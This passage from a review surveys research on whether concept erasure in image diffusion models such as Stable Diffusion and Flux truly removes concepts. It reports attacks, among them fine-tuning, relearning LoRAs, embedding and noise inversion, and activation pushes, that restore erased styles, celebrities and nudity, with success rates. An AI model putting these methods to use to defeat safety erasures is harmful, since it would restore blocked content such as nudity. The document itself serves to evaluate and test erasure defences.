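
For painting styles, Liu and Zhang measured how well CLIP matched each image to a description of the style. The score for Van Gogh was 0.189 for the original model, 0.055 after ESD and 0.191 after reverse training. DreamBooth raised it to 0.492, and raised Caravaggio's to 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the original model. Liu and Zhang count the DreamBooth scores as recovery beyond the original. However, CLIP scores between a picture and a text are normally far below 1, so the DreamBooth figures probably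 measure something else, and the results for reverse training are more believable.

Liu and Zhang also offer a formal criterion. Suppose an erasure makes the probability of generating a concept zero for a limited set of prompts. If a small change to the weights, together with a changed prompt, makes the probability positive again, the erasure has not really removed the concept. This is close to a definition, and it depends on what counts as small. Six minutes of training is small compared with retraining the model from scratch, but it might also be enough to teach the model an object it had never seen. Liu and Zhang did not test this.

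### Training on other people's faces

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues at MIT (2024) studied whether erased concepts come back when nobody is trying to recover them. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each erased model on images that left out the erased concepts.

Three of the methods were ESD, MACE and UCE. SDD, which is related to ESD, trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. EraseDiff has a similar goal but uses a different training procedure, while SalUn and SHS retrain the weights they identify as most important to the concept.

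The researchers tested each method on four erasure tasks: 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), and four categories of unsafe content (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment). They then fine-tuned the models on images from the same broad category. For the celebrities, they used 250 generated pictures of ten other famous people; for the objects, a few pictures each of things such as trout, roses and lobsters; and for unsafe content, I2P prompts whose images a classifier had never flagged. Fine-tuning lasted 1,000 steps. It used LoRA except on UCE models, where it changed all the weights.

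The table shows how often a detector or classifier found the erased concept before and after this fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
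| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Fine-tuning a model erased with ESD raised the share of recognisable images of the 100 erased celebrities from 14.4% to 95.0%, although the fine-tuning images showed none of them. After fine-tuning, the three objects erased with EraseDiff went from almost never appearing to appearing nearly every time.

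Some of the changes are less informative. SalUn had not erased the objects or the unsafe content, so little could return. The researchers left out SDD's result for unsafe content because that erasure had ruined the model's ability to generate any images. The Iron Man figures come from only five prompts, each run with a few random seeds. Suriyakumar and colleagues also describe a modest return for MACE on all four tasks, but on objects its rate fell slightly.

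The celebrity images are not entirely unrelated to the erased concepts. Pictures of George Takei don't show Jennifer Aniston, but they are portraits of a famous person with his name in the captions, and training on them could strengthen the general link between names and faces. This objection is weaker for objects, because it is hard to see how training on trout and lobsters would help a model recover automobiles. Yet fine-tuning almost completely undid the object erasures made by ESD, EraseDiff and SHS.

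The researchers ran three of the methods on three of the tasks with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and ESD and UCE behaved much the same way there. Celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9% after ESD and from 0.2% to 0.4% after UCE. Iron Man did not return after ESD, and unsafe content rose from 15.5% to 78.0%.

### How little training is enough, and why UCE held

Even a short fine-tuning run can partly undo an erasure. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned a MACE model that had ten celebrities erased. After 20 steps on 250 images, the detector recognised the erased celebrities in 12% of generated images. After 1,000 steps on only 50 images, it recognised them in 16%. The rate rose with both the number of training images and the number of steps.

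The number of erased concepts made a clear difference only for ESD. The more celebrities or objects it had erased, the more of them came back. ESD also did slightly better when it had changed all the U-Net's weights than when it had changed only some of them.

Fine-tuning recovered almost nothing from a model erased with UCE. LoRA fine-tuning brought nothing back, so the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights. They also trained only the cross-attention layers, which UCE edits, in case ordinary fine-tuning was spreading its changes too thinly to disturb the edit. With 5, 10 or 100 celebrities erased, the rate never rose above 0.4% on average.

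They suspect that UCE's erasure survives fine-tuning because its formula redirects the celebrity's name itself, while MACE's formula works mainly on the words around it. UCE works well for concepts tied to a particular word, but it had not removed unsafe content even before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also made some erased objects appear when the prompt asked for something else. After fine-tuning, a MACE model with cars and four other objects erased drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues find this more worrying than ordinary resurgence, since a user could get the content without asking for it. But it was rare. The highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 of roughly 2,000 prompts, for SDD with five objects erased. It never happened with SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff.

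These results raise a question about responsibility that Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open. If a company published a checkpoint without a certain celebrity's face, and a customer unknowingly brought the face back by fine-tuning the model on holiday photographs, either could reasonably blame the other.

### Golf clubs without golf balls

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, with more control over how closely the training images resembled the erased concept. For golf balls, they had a language model list ten concepts increasingly distant from the erased one: golf club, golf tee, driving range, miniature golf, tennis ball, baseball glove, soccer ball, frisbee, yoga mat and piano keyboard. They generated 50 images of each, told the image generator to leave out golf balls where they were likely to appear, and discarded any image in which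 a classifier still found one. Then they fine-tuned the erased models on one concept after another.

For Van Gogh, the ten concepts were kinds of art, such as Fauvism, Impressionism and Cubism. The team trained a classifier for each concept and ran it on 100 images per model. The classifiers recognised 98% of the original model's golf ball images and 98% of its Van Gogh images. The table gives the percentages for the erased models.

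| Method | Golf ball, erased | Golf ball, after 4 concepts | Golf ball, after all 10 | Van Gogh, erased | Van Gogh, after all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0 | 34 | 54 | 8 | 44 |
| SalUn | 0 | 35 | 46 | 15 | 70 |
| MACE | 0 | 11 | 15 | not tested | not tested |
| UCE | 1 | 1 | 11 | 31 | 53 |
| Receler | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| SPM | 29 | 65 | 53 | 73 | 75 |
| Concept ablation | 63 | 63 | 96 | 96 | 94 |

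Models erased with ESD and SalUn lost about half of their golf ball erasure after fine-tuning on other concepts, with no golf ball images. Much of that loss came after the first four concepts. The paper describes the order of the concepts inconsistently, but fine-tuning most likely started with those closest to golf balls, and the four closest all relate to golf. So the results don't show that fine-tuning on yoga mats and piano keyboards alone would have restored the models' ability to generate golf balls.

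The screening works less well for styles, because no clear line separates Van Gogh's style from similar ones. Fine-tuning on vivid landscapes and Impressionist paintings could teach a model some of his style directly, so its return after such training is weaker evidence of incomplete erasure than the return of golf balls.

UCE did well again, but the share of images that the classifier recognised as Brad Pitt still rose from 4% to 24%. That is a much larger change than in the MIT study, although George and colleagues call UCE resistant here because it stayed below their threshold for a revival. Receler kept the rate for golf balls down to 4%, but on a small nudity test of 20 I2P prompts its detection rate rose from 0% to 61%. An erasure method that resists fine-tuning for one concept may therefore fail for another.

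### Why some return might be unavoidable

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tried to explain resurgence mathematically, using a model far simpler than Stable Diffusion. The model takes no prompt and predicts noise by multiplying the noisy input $z_t$ by a single matrix $W$. The erased concept is a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$ in the space of inputs. They assume the erasure was perfect, so $W$ gives no output in those directions.

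Fine-tuning computes a gradient, which is the change in $W$ that would reduce the error fastest. The gradients from the new images cover some set of directions $\mathcal{S}$. If $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ overlap, part of each gradient falls within the forgotten directions. With $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ for the part of something that lies in $\mathcal{C}$, their bound is

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}} \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t \rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

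Here $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the two sets of directions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). As in the training formula for Stable Diffusion, $a_t$ is the share of clean image at step $t$. The gradient is largest when the input is nearly pure noise.

The size of the gradient doesn't settle how far the weights move. That also depends on how much the fine-tuning images vary along the forgotten directions. Call the largest such variance $\lambda$. For one best step along the gradient, the change in $W$ satisfies

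$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}} \Delta W \rVert_F \ge \frac{\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{a_t \lambda + (1-a_t)}$$

(The main text of the paper has an extra factor of 2 on the right, which its own proof doesn't support.)

Suppose $a_t = 0.36$ and the new images push the weights in one direction, at 60 degrees to the only forgotten direction, so $\gamma = 0.25$. The gradient in the forgotten direction is then at least 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. The weights move by at least 0.40 if the new images have a variance of 1 along that direction, and by at least 0.59 if the variance is 0.1. When the images vary little in a direction, the loss constrains the weights less there, so a small gradient can move them a long way.

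Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable, and they argue that a little overlap is likely in a space with so many dimensions. The bound is weaker than this conclusion because it uses the smallest overlap between any fine-tuning direction and the forgotten ones. A single fine-tuning direction at right angles to $\mathcal{C}$ therefore makes $\gamma$ zero, and the bound guarantees nothing. This will be the normal case, since a varied set of images pushes the weights in more directions than one concept takes up.

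Fine-tuning can change the weights without bringing the concept back. Training adds noise in every direction, so the simple model would learn to predict noise in the forgotten directions whatever images it was trained on. If those images contained nothing along $\mathcal{C}$, the model would learn to treat everything there as noise and remove it, which is the opposite of drawing the concept. The mathematics shows that fine-tuning will affect the forgotten directions, but not that the model will be able to draw Jennifer Aniston again.

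The simple model also leaves out prompts, attention and every nonlinear layer, and it assumes that every method erases the concept perfectly. It therefore can't explain why fine-tuning undid ESD's erasures but left UCE's mostly intact. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the argument extends to nonlinear models.

Something similar happens in nonlinear networks. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had been made to forget particular training examples. They report in *From Dormant to Deleted* that fine-tuning on only the remaining examples raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from around 50% to nearly 100%. They saw this with many unlearning methods, and studied it because researchers had found the same weakness in language models.

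### Relearning on Flux

The resurgence results come from Stable Diffusion, and the little evidence about newer models suggests that erased concepts return less reliably. *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* (2026), which introduces an erasure method for Flux called ARCE, reports that erased concepts "did not reliably reappear" in Flux after fine-tuning on different data. This is a short remark in the supplement, with no figures for the older methods. ARCE's own test was also easier. It attached a ready-made eraser to a Flux model after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning could not weaken the eraser.

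Deliberate relearning does work on Flux. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) introduced the first attack of this kind, ReFLUX, in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*. They began by investigating why prompt attacks developed for Stable Diffusion work poorly on Flux. One reason is that Flux relies on a text encoder called T5, whose embeddings reflect whole sentences more than single words. When they computed Ring-A-Bell's direction for nudity and looked up the nearest vocabulary entries, CLIP gave related words, while T5 gave "matter", "taking" and "according". T5's embeddings are also nearly 18 times larger, and searching for a single prompt could take more than 20 minutes.

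Flux has no separate cross-attention layers, since words and image positions share the same attention. Jiang and colleagues found that erasure methods on Flux all still lower the attention from image positions to the concept's words. When they simply raised that attention again, it grew out of control and distorted the images. Their attack, ReFLUX, therefore raises it while penalising large or sharply concentrated values. A second part of its objective pushes the model's predictions towards the concept, much like ESD in reverse, and a third keeps the rest of the picture the same. An attacker trains a 3.57-megabyte LoRA add-on once per concept and can then use it with any prompt.

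In September 2026, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published *Concept Score Relearning*, which uses one objective for both Stable Diffusion and Flux. The original model first generates 40 pictures of the erased concept. The program adds noise to them and asks the original model for two predictions, one with the concept's name $c$ and one with an empty prompt. With $f_\phi$ for the original model's prediction, the target is

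$$\mathcal{T}_\eta = f_\phi(z_t, t) + \eta\left[f_\phi(z_t, c, t) - f_\phi(z_t, t)\right]$$

and training moves the erased model's prediction for $c$ towards it. On Stable Diffusion the predictions are of noise. On Flux they are of velocity, which describes how the latent moves along the path between noise and image.

This is ESD's target with the minus sign changed to a plus. At $\eta = 1$, the erased model learns to copy the original, and Van Gogh's value would move from 0.10 back to 0.30. Tae and colleagues use $\eta = 3$, which gives a target of 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.50, well above the original's 0.30.

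The nudity test used 95 I2P prompts with three images each and counted only detections of explicit nudity (a looser count gives higher rates). The table gives the strict rates in per cent, with averages for ReFLUX calculated from the individual results. EAP is an erasure method that tries to protect the concepts it would damage most, and ConceptPrune removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the concept being erased.

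| Erasure method | SD 1.4, erased | SD 1.4, ReFLUX | SD 1.4, Concept Score Relearning | Flux, erased | Flux, ReFLUX | Flux, Concept Score Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.70 | 8.77 | 35.79 | 3.51 | 3.51 | 33.33 |
| EraseAnything | 12.98 | 24.56 | 59.30 | 10.18 | 17.19 | 52.63 |
| Concept ablation | 10.53 | 13.68 | 38.25 | 18.60 | 21.75 | 53.33 |
| EAP | 1.75 | 3.16 | 33.33 | 1.75 | 22.81 | 53.68 |
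| ConceptPrune | 23.86 | 25.26 | 55.09 | 9.47 | 1.05 | 51.58 |
| MACE | 1.75 | 2.11 | 20.00 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 58.25 |
| Average | 8.60 | 12.92 | 40.29 | 7.60 | 11.40 | 50.47 |

Before erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 52.28% and Flux scored 19.65%. Concept Score Relearning therefore brought back most of what the erasures had removed from Stable Diffusion. On Flux, it produced two and a half times as much nudity as the original model, so much of the Flux figure is amplification rather than recovery.

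ReFLUX did surprisingly badly on Flux, the model it was designed for. It made no difference on models erased with ESD or MACE, and all three prompt attacks tested scored higher on average, with Ring-A-Bell at about 20%. That doesn't fit well with Jiang and colleagues' argument that prompt attacks fail on Flux. But Tae and colleagues ran the competing attacks themselves, and on Stable Diffusion they had to switch off two parts of ReFLUX's objective because these made training unstable. When 20 volunteers compared pictures of other concepts, they rated how well the concept had returned almost equally for the two methods, at 4.52 out of 5 for ReFLUX and 4.62 for Concept Score Relearning.

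Painting styles were harder to restore on Flux. After ESD erased Van Gogh's style, a classifier placed him among its top three artists for none of 50 images. Concept Score Relearning raised this to only 12%, slightly less than the 14% for UnlearnDiffAtk. On Stable Diffusion, the same attack raised the rate after ESD from 4% to 36%.

Tae and colleagues varied the ingredients on ESD models with nudity erased. Each result comes from one run, so small differences mean little.

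| Change to the attack | SD 1.4 | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 32.98% | 38.25% |
| Copying the original exactly ($\eta = 1$) | 17.89% | 10.88% |
| One picture instead of 40 | 21.40% | 15.09% |
| A quarter of the training steps | 11.93% | 21.40% |
| Landscapes instead of pictures of the concept | 10.53% | 2.81% |

A few minutes of training on a single generated picture is enough to partly restore an erased concept. Whether the training pictures show the concept matters a great deal, even though the target uses the concept's name in every case. When trained on landscapes, Flux did no better than the erased model did without any attack.

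The full procedure takes about 2.4 minutes on Stable Diffusion and 5 on Flux, using one data-centre GPU. But it needs the original model to supply both the pictures and the target, so it is more useful for testing erasures than for obtaining forbidden content. Without the original, an attacker would have to collect pictures of the concept elsewhere and train on those, as with DreamBooth.

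## Was the concept still in the weights, or did the attack put it back?

When an attack gets an erased model to draw a golf ball again, the ability to draw one may have stayed in the weights all along. In that case, the erasure cut only the link between the words and that ability, the attack found another way to trigger it, and the promise of permanent removal was false. Alternatively, the attack may have supplied the golf ball itself through its example photographs, its training or its search. The erasure may then have worked, and the attacker taught the model something new.

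Whether a concept was still in the weights or the attack put it back is a matter of degree, because a model trained without images of golf balls has still been trained on images of white spheres and dimpled surfaces. An attack should need a much smaller input to recover a concept that is still in the weights than to produce one the model never learned. The most informative experiment is therefore to run the same attack on a model trained without the concept. Where no such model exists, the size of the input is the next best guide.

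By that measure, the attacks differ enormously. UnlearnDiffAtk made Van Gogh the top-ranked style for 16 of 50 prompts by adding three word pieces to each. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to choose three pieces from CLIP's vocabulary, so the choice carries less than 50 bits, or about six bytes. That is too little to describe a painting style, so the style must have come from the model. A learned embedding has 768 numbers, which take up about 3,000 bytes. A grid of starting noise has about 16,000 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, and the add-on that ReFLUX trains takes up 3.57 megabytes. When an attack adds more information, its success is weaker evidence of what the weights held before.

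### Film characters and a missing zero

Pham and colleagues' two checks on whether textual inversion can supply a concept by itself both used models that nobody had erased anything from.

Pham and colleagues used textual inversion to teach Stable Diffusion 1.4 four film characters. They first searched LAION-5B, the collection of captioned web images behind Stable Diffusion's training data, for images similar to a picture of each character. Sonic and Miles Morales turned up many times, Gwen Stacy only a few times, and Spider-Man 2099 not at all. Textual inversion worked significantly worse for the last two. Pham and colleagues say Spider-Man 2099 was missing because he first appeared in a film released after the dataset, but he has been in comics since 1992, so the training data may have contained a few drawings of him. It certainly included plenty of images of the ordinary Spider-Man. If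 textual inversion worked poorly even for a variation on a familiar costume, it is unlikely to be good at supplying concepts that the model never learned.

The other check comes closer to the ideal experiment. Pham and colleagues trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one without any zeros, and then used textual inversion to get a zero out of each. The inversion worked worse on the model trained without zeros.

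Both results consist of sample pictures with no success rates, and "worse" could include partial success. Still, they make it likely that most of Concept Inversion's recoveries relied on what was already in the weights, especially for objects such as parachutes that were recovered almost completely. Weak recoveries are harder to interpret. The 28.6% for golf balls after ESD could mean that some of the ability survived, or that the example photographs supplied a rough version of it.

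### Does erasure only filter the input?

Pham and colleagues hypothesize that erasure works as input filtering, suppressing a concept only for its name and nearby inputs. Their main evidence is that embeddings learned for Van Gogh's style on models treated with ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia and Safe Latent Diffusion also made the original model draw his style. An embedding that exploited a quirk of the edited weights would have no particular reason to work on the unedited ones. The simpler explanation is that the edited and original models share a route from the embedding to the style, and that erasure blocked only the route from the name.

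The transfer result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an erased model is a close copy of the original. An embedding for a particular teapot that neither model had seen would probably also transfer between them. Transfer therefore shows that the models still work in mostly the same way, but not that the concept of Van Gogh survived erasure.

Pham and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how faithfully each learned word reproduced its concept and how well it combined with new scenes. The erased models did about as well as the original on both. This fits the idea that the concept was still in the weights better than the idea that the attack rebuilt it, since a concept rebuilt from a few photographs should be harder to place in new scenes.

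### Adding random noise

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance, where the model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from destruction, where the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. (This is a different Lu from the one who led the work on MACE.) They tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three painters' styles, using not only learned embeddings and prompts but several probes that give the model different amounts of help.

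One probe gives the model no information about the concept. At each step of generation, it removes some noise as usual and then adds extra random noise, so the image strays further from its usual path. Lu and colleagues try this at seven strengths and keep the image that CLIP matches best to the concept. Choosing one image from a handful adds only a few bits of information, so if an erased concept such as a golf ball appears, it almost certainly comes from the model.

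In another probe, the original model runs the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finishes the picture. This gives the erased model much more help, because the early steps largely settle the layout. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept, in per cent, and the last column gives the same measure for concepts that were not erased. The original model scored 78.0% on the concepts that were later erased.

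| Method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Original model starts the picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
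| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

RECE extends UCE by repeatedly finding embeddings that would bring the concept back and erasing those too. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts, then trains the model against them. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict noise badly on the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model.

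For ESD-x, extra noise alone raised recognition from 3.6% to 30.7%. The usual sampler for these models adds no noise. When Lu and colleagues switched to a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount, the ESD-x models drew the concept in 20.4% of images and the ESD-u models in 13.0%. A user could do this by accident just by choosing a different sampler. Random noise contains no information about what a church looks like, so this is strong evidence that ESD left much of the ability in place.

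The gradient-ascent result helps answer the worry that a strong enough search can make any model draw anything. Textual inversion used the same pictures and the same kind of search on every model, but it recovered 65.9% from ESD-x and only 0.6% from gradient ascent. If the pictures were supplying the concept, they should have supplied it to both. The comparison is imperfect because gradient ascent also damaged the model heavily, reducing recognition of unrelated concepts to 52.2%. But general damage alone doesn't explain why the model still draws about half of everything else and almost never the erased concept. It may resist the concept more than a model that had never learned it would.

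Lu and colleagues' other two probes are harder to interpret. For inpainting, they hid part of a picture of the concept and asked the erased model to fill it in. The task-vector model resisted textual inversion but still filled in recognisable parts of *The Starry Night*. However, a model that had never seen the painting might also continue the swirls from the visible sky. The classifier's scores can't rule this out, because the classifier judged the whole picture, most of which was genuine.

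Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model drew in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger. Models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one consistent substitute, while those erased with ESD produced a wide variety of pictures. Lu and colleagues think a model that has lost a concept draws the closest related one instead, while a model that avoids the concept stops following the prompt. They acknowledge that this test can mislead, since avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes.

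The paper's appendix sketches a proof that adding noise gives the erased concept a nonzero probability of appearing. This does little to show whether the concept was still in the weights, because random noise can in principle produce any image, even in a model that was never trained on the concept. The useful evidence is how often the concept appears.

### Starting from the right noise

Because generation starts from a grid of random noise, an attacker can leave the prompt empty and search for a starting grid that produces the concept. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues did this in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), finding starting noise that reconstructs what a model had supposedly lost. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) develops the idea into an attack that uses no text.

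*TINA* relies on DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. Running it backwards should lead from a picture to the noise that produces it. With $a_t$ for the share of clean image at step $t$, as before, one backward step is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}}\,z_{t-1} + \left(\sqrt{1-a_t} - \sqrt{\frac{a_t(1-a_{t-1})}{a_{t-1}}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$$

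The problem is that $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation. Ordinary inversion uses the noise prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead of the one for $z_t$, which introduces a small error at every step. *TINA* starts from that result and adjusts $z_t$ until the two sides match. Suppose $a_t$ falls from 0.64 to 0.36 and one number in the cleaner latent is 1.0. The two coefficients are then 0.75 and 0.35. If the first noise estimate is 0.20, the first guess for that number in $z_t$ is 0.82. But if the U-Net predicts 0.30 when it receives 0.82, the right side is 0.855, so *TINA* adjusts the value and checks again.

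The target pictures come from the original model. After finding the noise, the program starts the erased model from it with an empty prompt, and a classifier checks the result. For tench, *TINA* succeeded on 70% of pictures against ESD and 72% against STEREO, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 46% and 2%. For Van Gogh's style the rates were 70% and 44%. Against the eight nudity erasures, *TINA* succeeded at least 71% of the time. Xiang and colleagues concluded that erasure methods hide concepts and leave the visual knowledge in the weights.

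Better corrections to the inversion steps should raise the success rate even on a model with no trace of the concept, so a higher rate doesn't show that the concept was still in the weights. Inversion runs the sampler backwards from a picture to noise. If every backward step satisfied the equation exactly, running the sampler forwards from that noise would return the starting picture whatever the network had learned, because each forward step undoes a backward one. The noise has as many numbers as the compressed picture, so it can hold all of the picture's information. People who edit photographs with these models routinely use inversion on pictures the model has never seen.

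The same team identified the problem in *TINA+*, published in August 2026. As a control, they ran the original attack on a U-Net with random weights. The attack reconstructed recognisable images of Taylor Swift, even though the network had learned nothing about pictures.

*TINA+* tries to rule out such false recoveries by checking the path from picture to noise. In ordinary diffusion, the sum of the squared numbers in the latent drifts towards the number of entries $D$, which is 16,384 here. Its expected value at step $t$ is

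$$m_t = a_t\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2 + (1-a_t)D$$

On the random network, the sum moved the wrong way. The new attack adds a penalty when the sum falls more than ten standard deviations below its expected value $m_t$. For example, if the clean latent's sum is 12,000, then at $a_t = 0.5$ the expected sum is 14,192 with a standard deviation of about 142, so the penalty starts at roughly 12,770. With this penalty, the three Taylor Swift reconstructions that Xiang and colleagues show from the random network no longer pass the identity detector.

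The attack still worked on the erased models. For tench, its success rate fell only from 70% to 64% against ESD and from 72% to 66% against STEREO. For Van Gogh, it fell from 70% to 60% against ESD and rose from 44% to 46% against STEREO. So most of the original success did not depend on the kind of path that the random network needed.

A random network is an easy control to pass, though. The harder test would use a model trained on a wide range of images but none of a tench, and such a model might still reconstruct one along an ordinary path. The penalty also checks only one total, and a grid can have the right total and still encode a church. The results add to the doubt, because the success rate of *TINA+* for churches stayed between 78% and 94% across eight erasure methods, while UnlearnDiffAtk's ranged from 4% to 98%. Either every method left the ability to draw churches equally intact,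 or *TINA+* depends little on what the method did.

The failures on Van Gogh are better evidence that the weights matter. When attacks on STEREO failed, the reconstructed pictures kept the composition but lost the brushwork and colours. If the noise had carried the whole picture, it should have carried those too. Xiang and colleagues suspect that STEREO's training disturbed the model's internal representation of the style, and that styles are easier to disturb because they are spread more widely through the weights.

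Among these projects, Pham and colleagues and the *TINA+* team ran their searches on models that had never learned the concept. Only the digit model had learned similar concepts but not the target. That is the most important comparison, but the model is far smaller than Stable Diffusion. Lu and colleagues compare erased models with the original, which shows how much of the concept came back but can't separate what survived erasure from what the probe supplied.

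### Directions copied from the original model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues tried a more targeted probe. They changed the activations, the numbers that pass between the U-Net's layers as it generates an image, and left the prompt, starting noise and weights unchanged.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a long learned list. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as cats. Shi and colleagues trained autoencoders only on the original model, then used them to analyse activations from both that model and the erased one. They ran pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and recorded how much each feature's average response changed. A feature scores highly if it separates the two prompts consistently in the original model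 but no longer does so in the erased one. Suppose a feature's responses differ by 2.0 in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 0.5 in the erased model. Its consistency is 2.0 / 0.5 = 4, a quarter of the difference remains, and the score is 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.

They kept ten such features at each of three places in the U-Net and turned them into one fixed push per place:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,d$$

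Here $h$ is the activation, $d$ is the direction built from the original model's values for the chosen features, and $\alpha$ is the strength, chosen on separate scenes. The push is the same for every prompt, step and position in the image, so it can't specify the outline of a bicycle, and the erased model has to produce that outline itself.

The study covers 13 concepts and six erasure methods. The erasure had worked well enough to test in 67 of the 78 combinations. Shi and colleagues compared their push with several other pushes of the same size. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the concept.

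| What the program added | All 67 | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted characters and logos | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, original model | 89 | 100 | 71 | 94 | 91 |
| Features that erasure weakened | 40 | 68 | 24 | 17 | 66 |
| Average difference between prompts, without features | 20 | 20 | 37 | 4 | 18 |
| Another concept's features | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Random features | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

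The erased models scored 0% with nothing added. Random features and another concept's features gave low rates, so recovery depends on the direction of the added change, not just its size. But that direction comes from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that it can make the concept appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, and they say their audit can't establish how much information the erased weights retained. The audit shows that the erased model still responds to the original model's internal signal for a cat.

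That is roughly what one would expect from an edit to cross-attention, since ESD-x changes the layers that turn words into such signals but not the layers that turn signals into pictures. ESD-u changes those other layers, so the push should work less well after it, and it did. By Shi and colleagues' criterion, which requires beating random features by 20 percentage points, the push recovered 8 of 13 concepts after ESD-x and 5 of 13 after ESD-u. For cats, the recovery rate was 74% after ESD-x and 10% after ESD-u, but bicycles came back in every image after both.

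The headline count of 40 recoveries in 67 combinations is optimistic. Shi and colleagues used two rules for choosing where to push, which gave 22 and 37 recoveries, and reached 40 by taking the better result for each combination on the same test scenes. They call this part of the study exploratory. In a fresh test with the probe fixed in advance, cats came back after UCE in 7 of 48 images with the push and in none with random features, which falls short of their own 20-point margin. On Flux, one breed of dog came back in 11 of 48 images with the push and 8 of 48 with random features, which is hardly a difference.

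Detectors can also give high scores to images that show only fragments of a concept. Some images showed cat fur without a cat, and some bicycle images showed repeated frames in place of the person the prompt had asked for. When three people judged a sample of the cat images, 10 of 20 showed a recognisable cat in the scene the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 with random features.

This method recovered Van Gogh's style in at most 15% of images. The plain average difference, which skips the autoencoder, did better on his style and on styles generally. A failure to recover a style may therefore reflect the probe's limits rather than the style's absence from the model.

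### Pictures and training together

In *LURE*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) model generation with a function of the prompt, the weights and the latent, and argue that disturbing any of the three can bring an erased concept back. The function measures the mismatch between a prompt and the model's output. It is close to zero for the original model and positive after erasure, and their theorem gives a shift in the weights that lowers it again.

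The theorem can't show that the concept survived, because there is always a shift in the weights that restores the original behaviour. The difference between the original and erased weights is one such shift. The formula also needs certain matrices of second derivatives to be invertible. This doesn't follow from the smoothness that Sun and colleagues assume, and it will often be false in very large networks, where many different settings of the weights give nearly the same output.

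LURE trains the erased model on pictures of the concept, captioned with its name, using the same objective that originally trained Stable Diffusion. When it restores several concepts at once, a second term pushes the model's noise predictions for different concepts towards right angles, so that recovering churches doesn't interfere with recovering parachutes. A further check during generation keeps the image close to the target concept. Sun and colleagues show several objects returning together in models erased with UCE, RECE and a newer method called SPEED.

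Training on labelled pictures would also teach a model a concept it had never learned, so a success with LURE doesn't show whether the concept was still in the weights or the attack put it back. The accidental recoveries after fine-tuning on unrelated objects are better evidence that it was still there, because those training pictures can't have supplied the concept.

### The edit reveals its target

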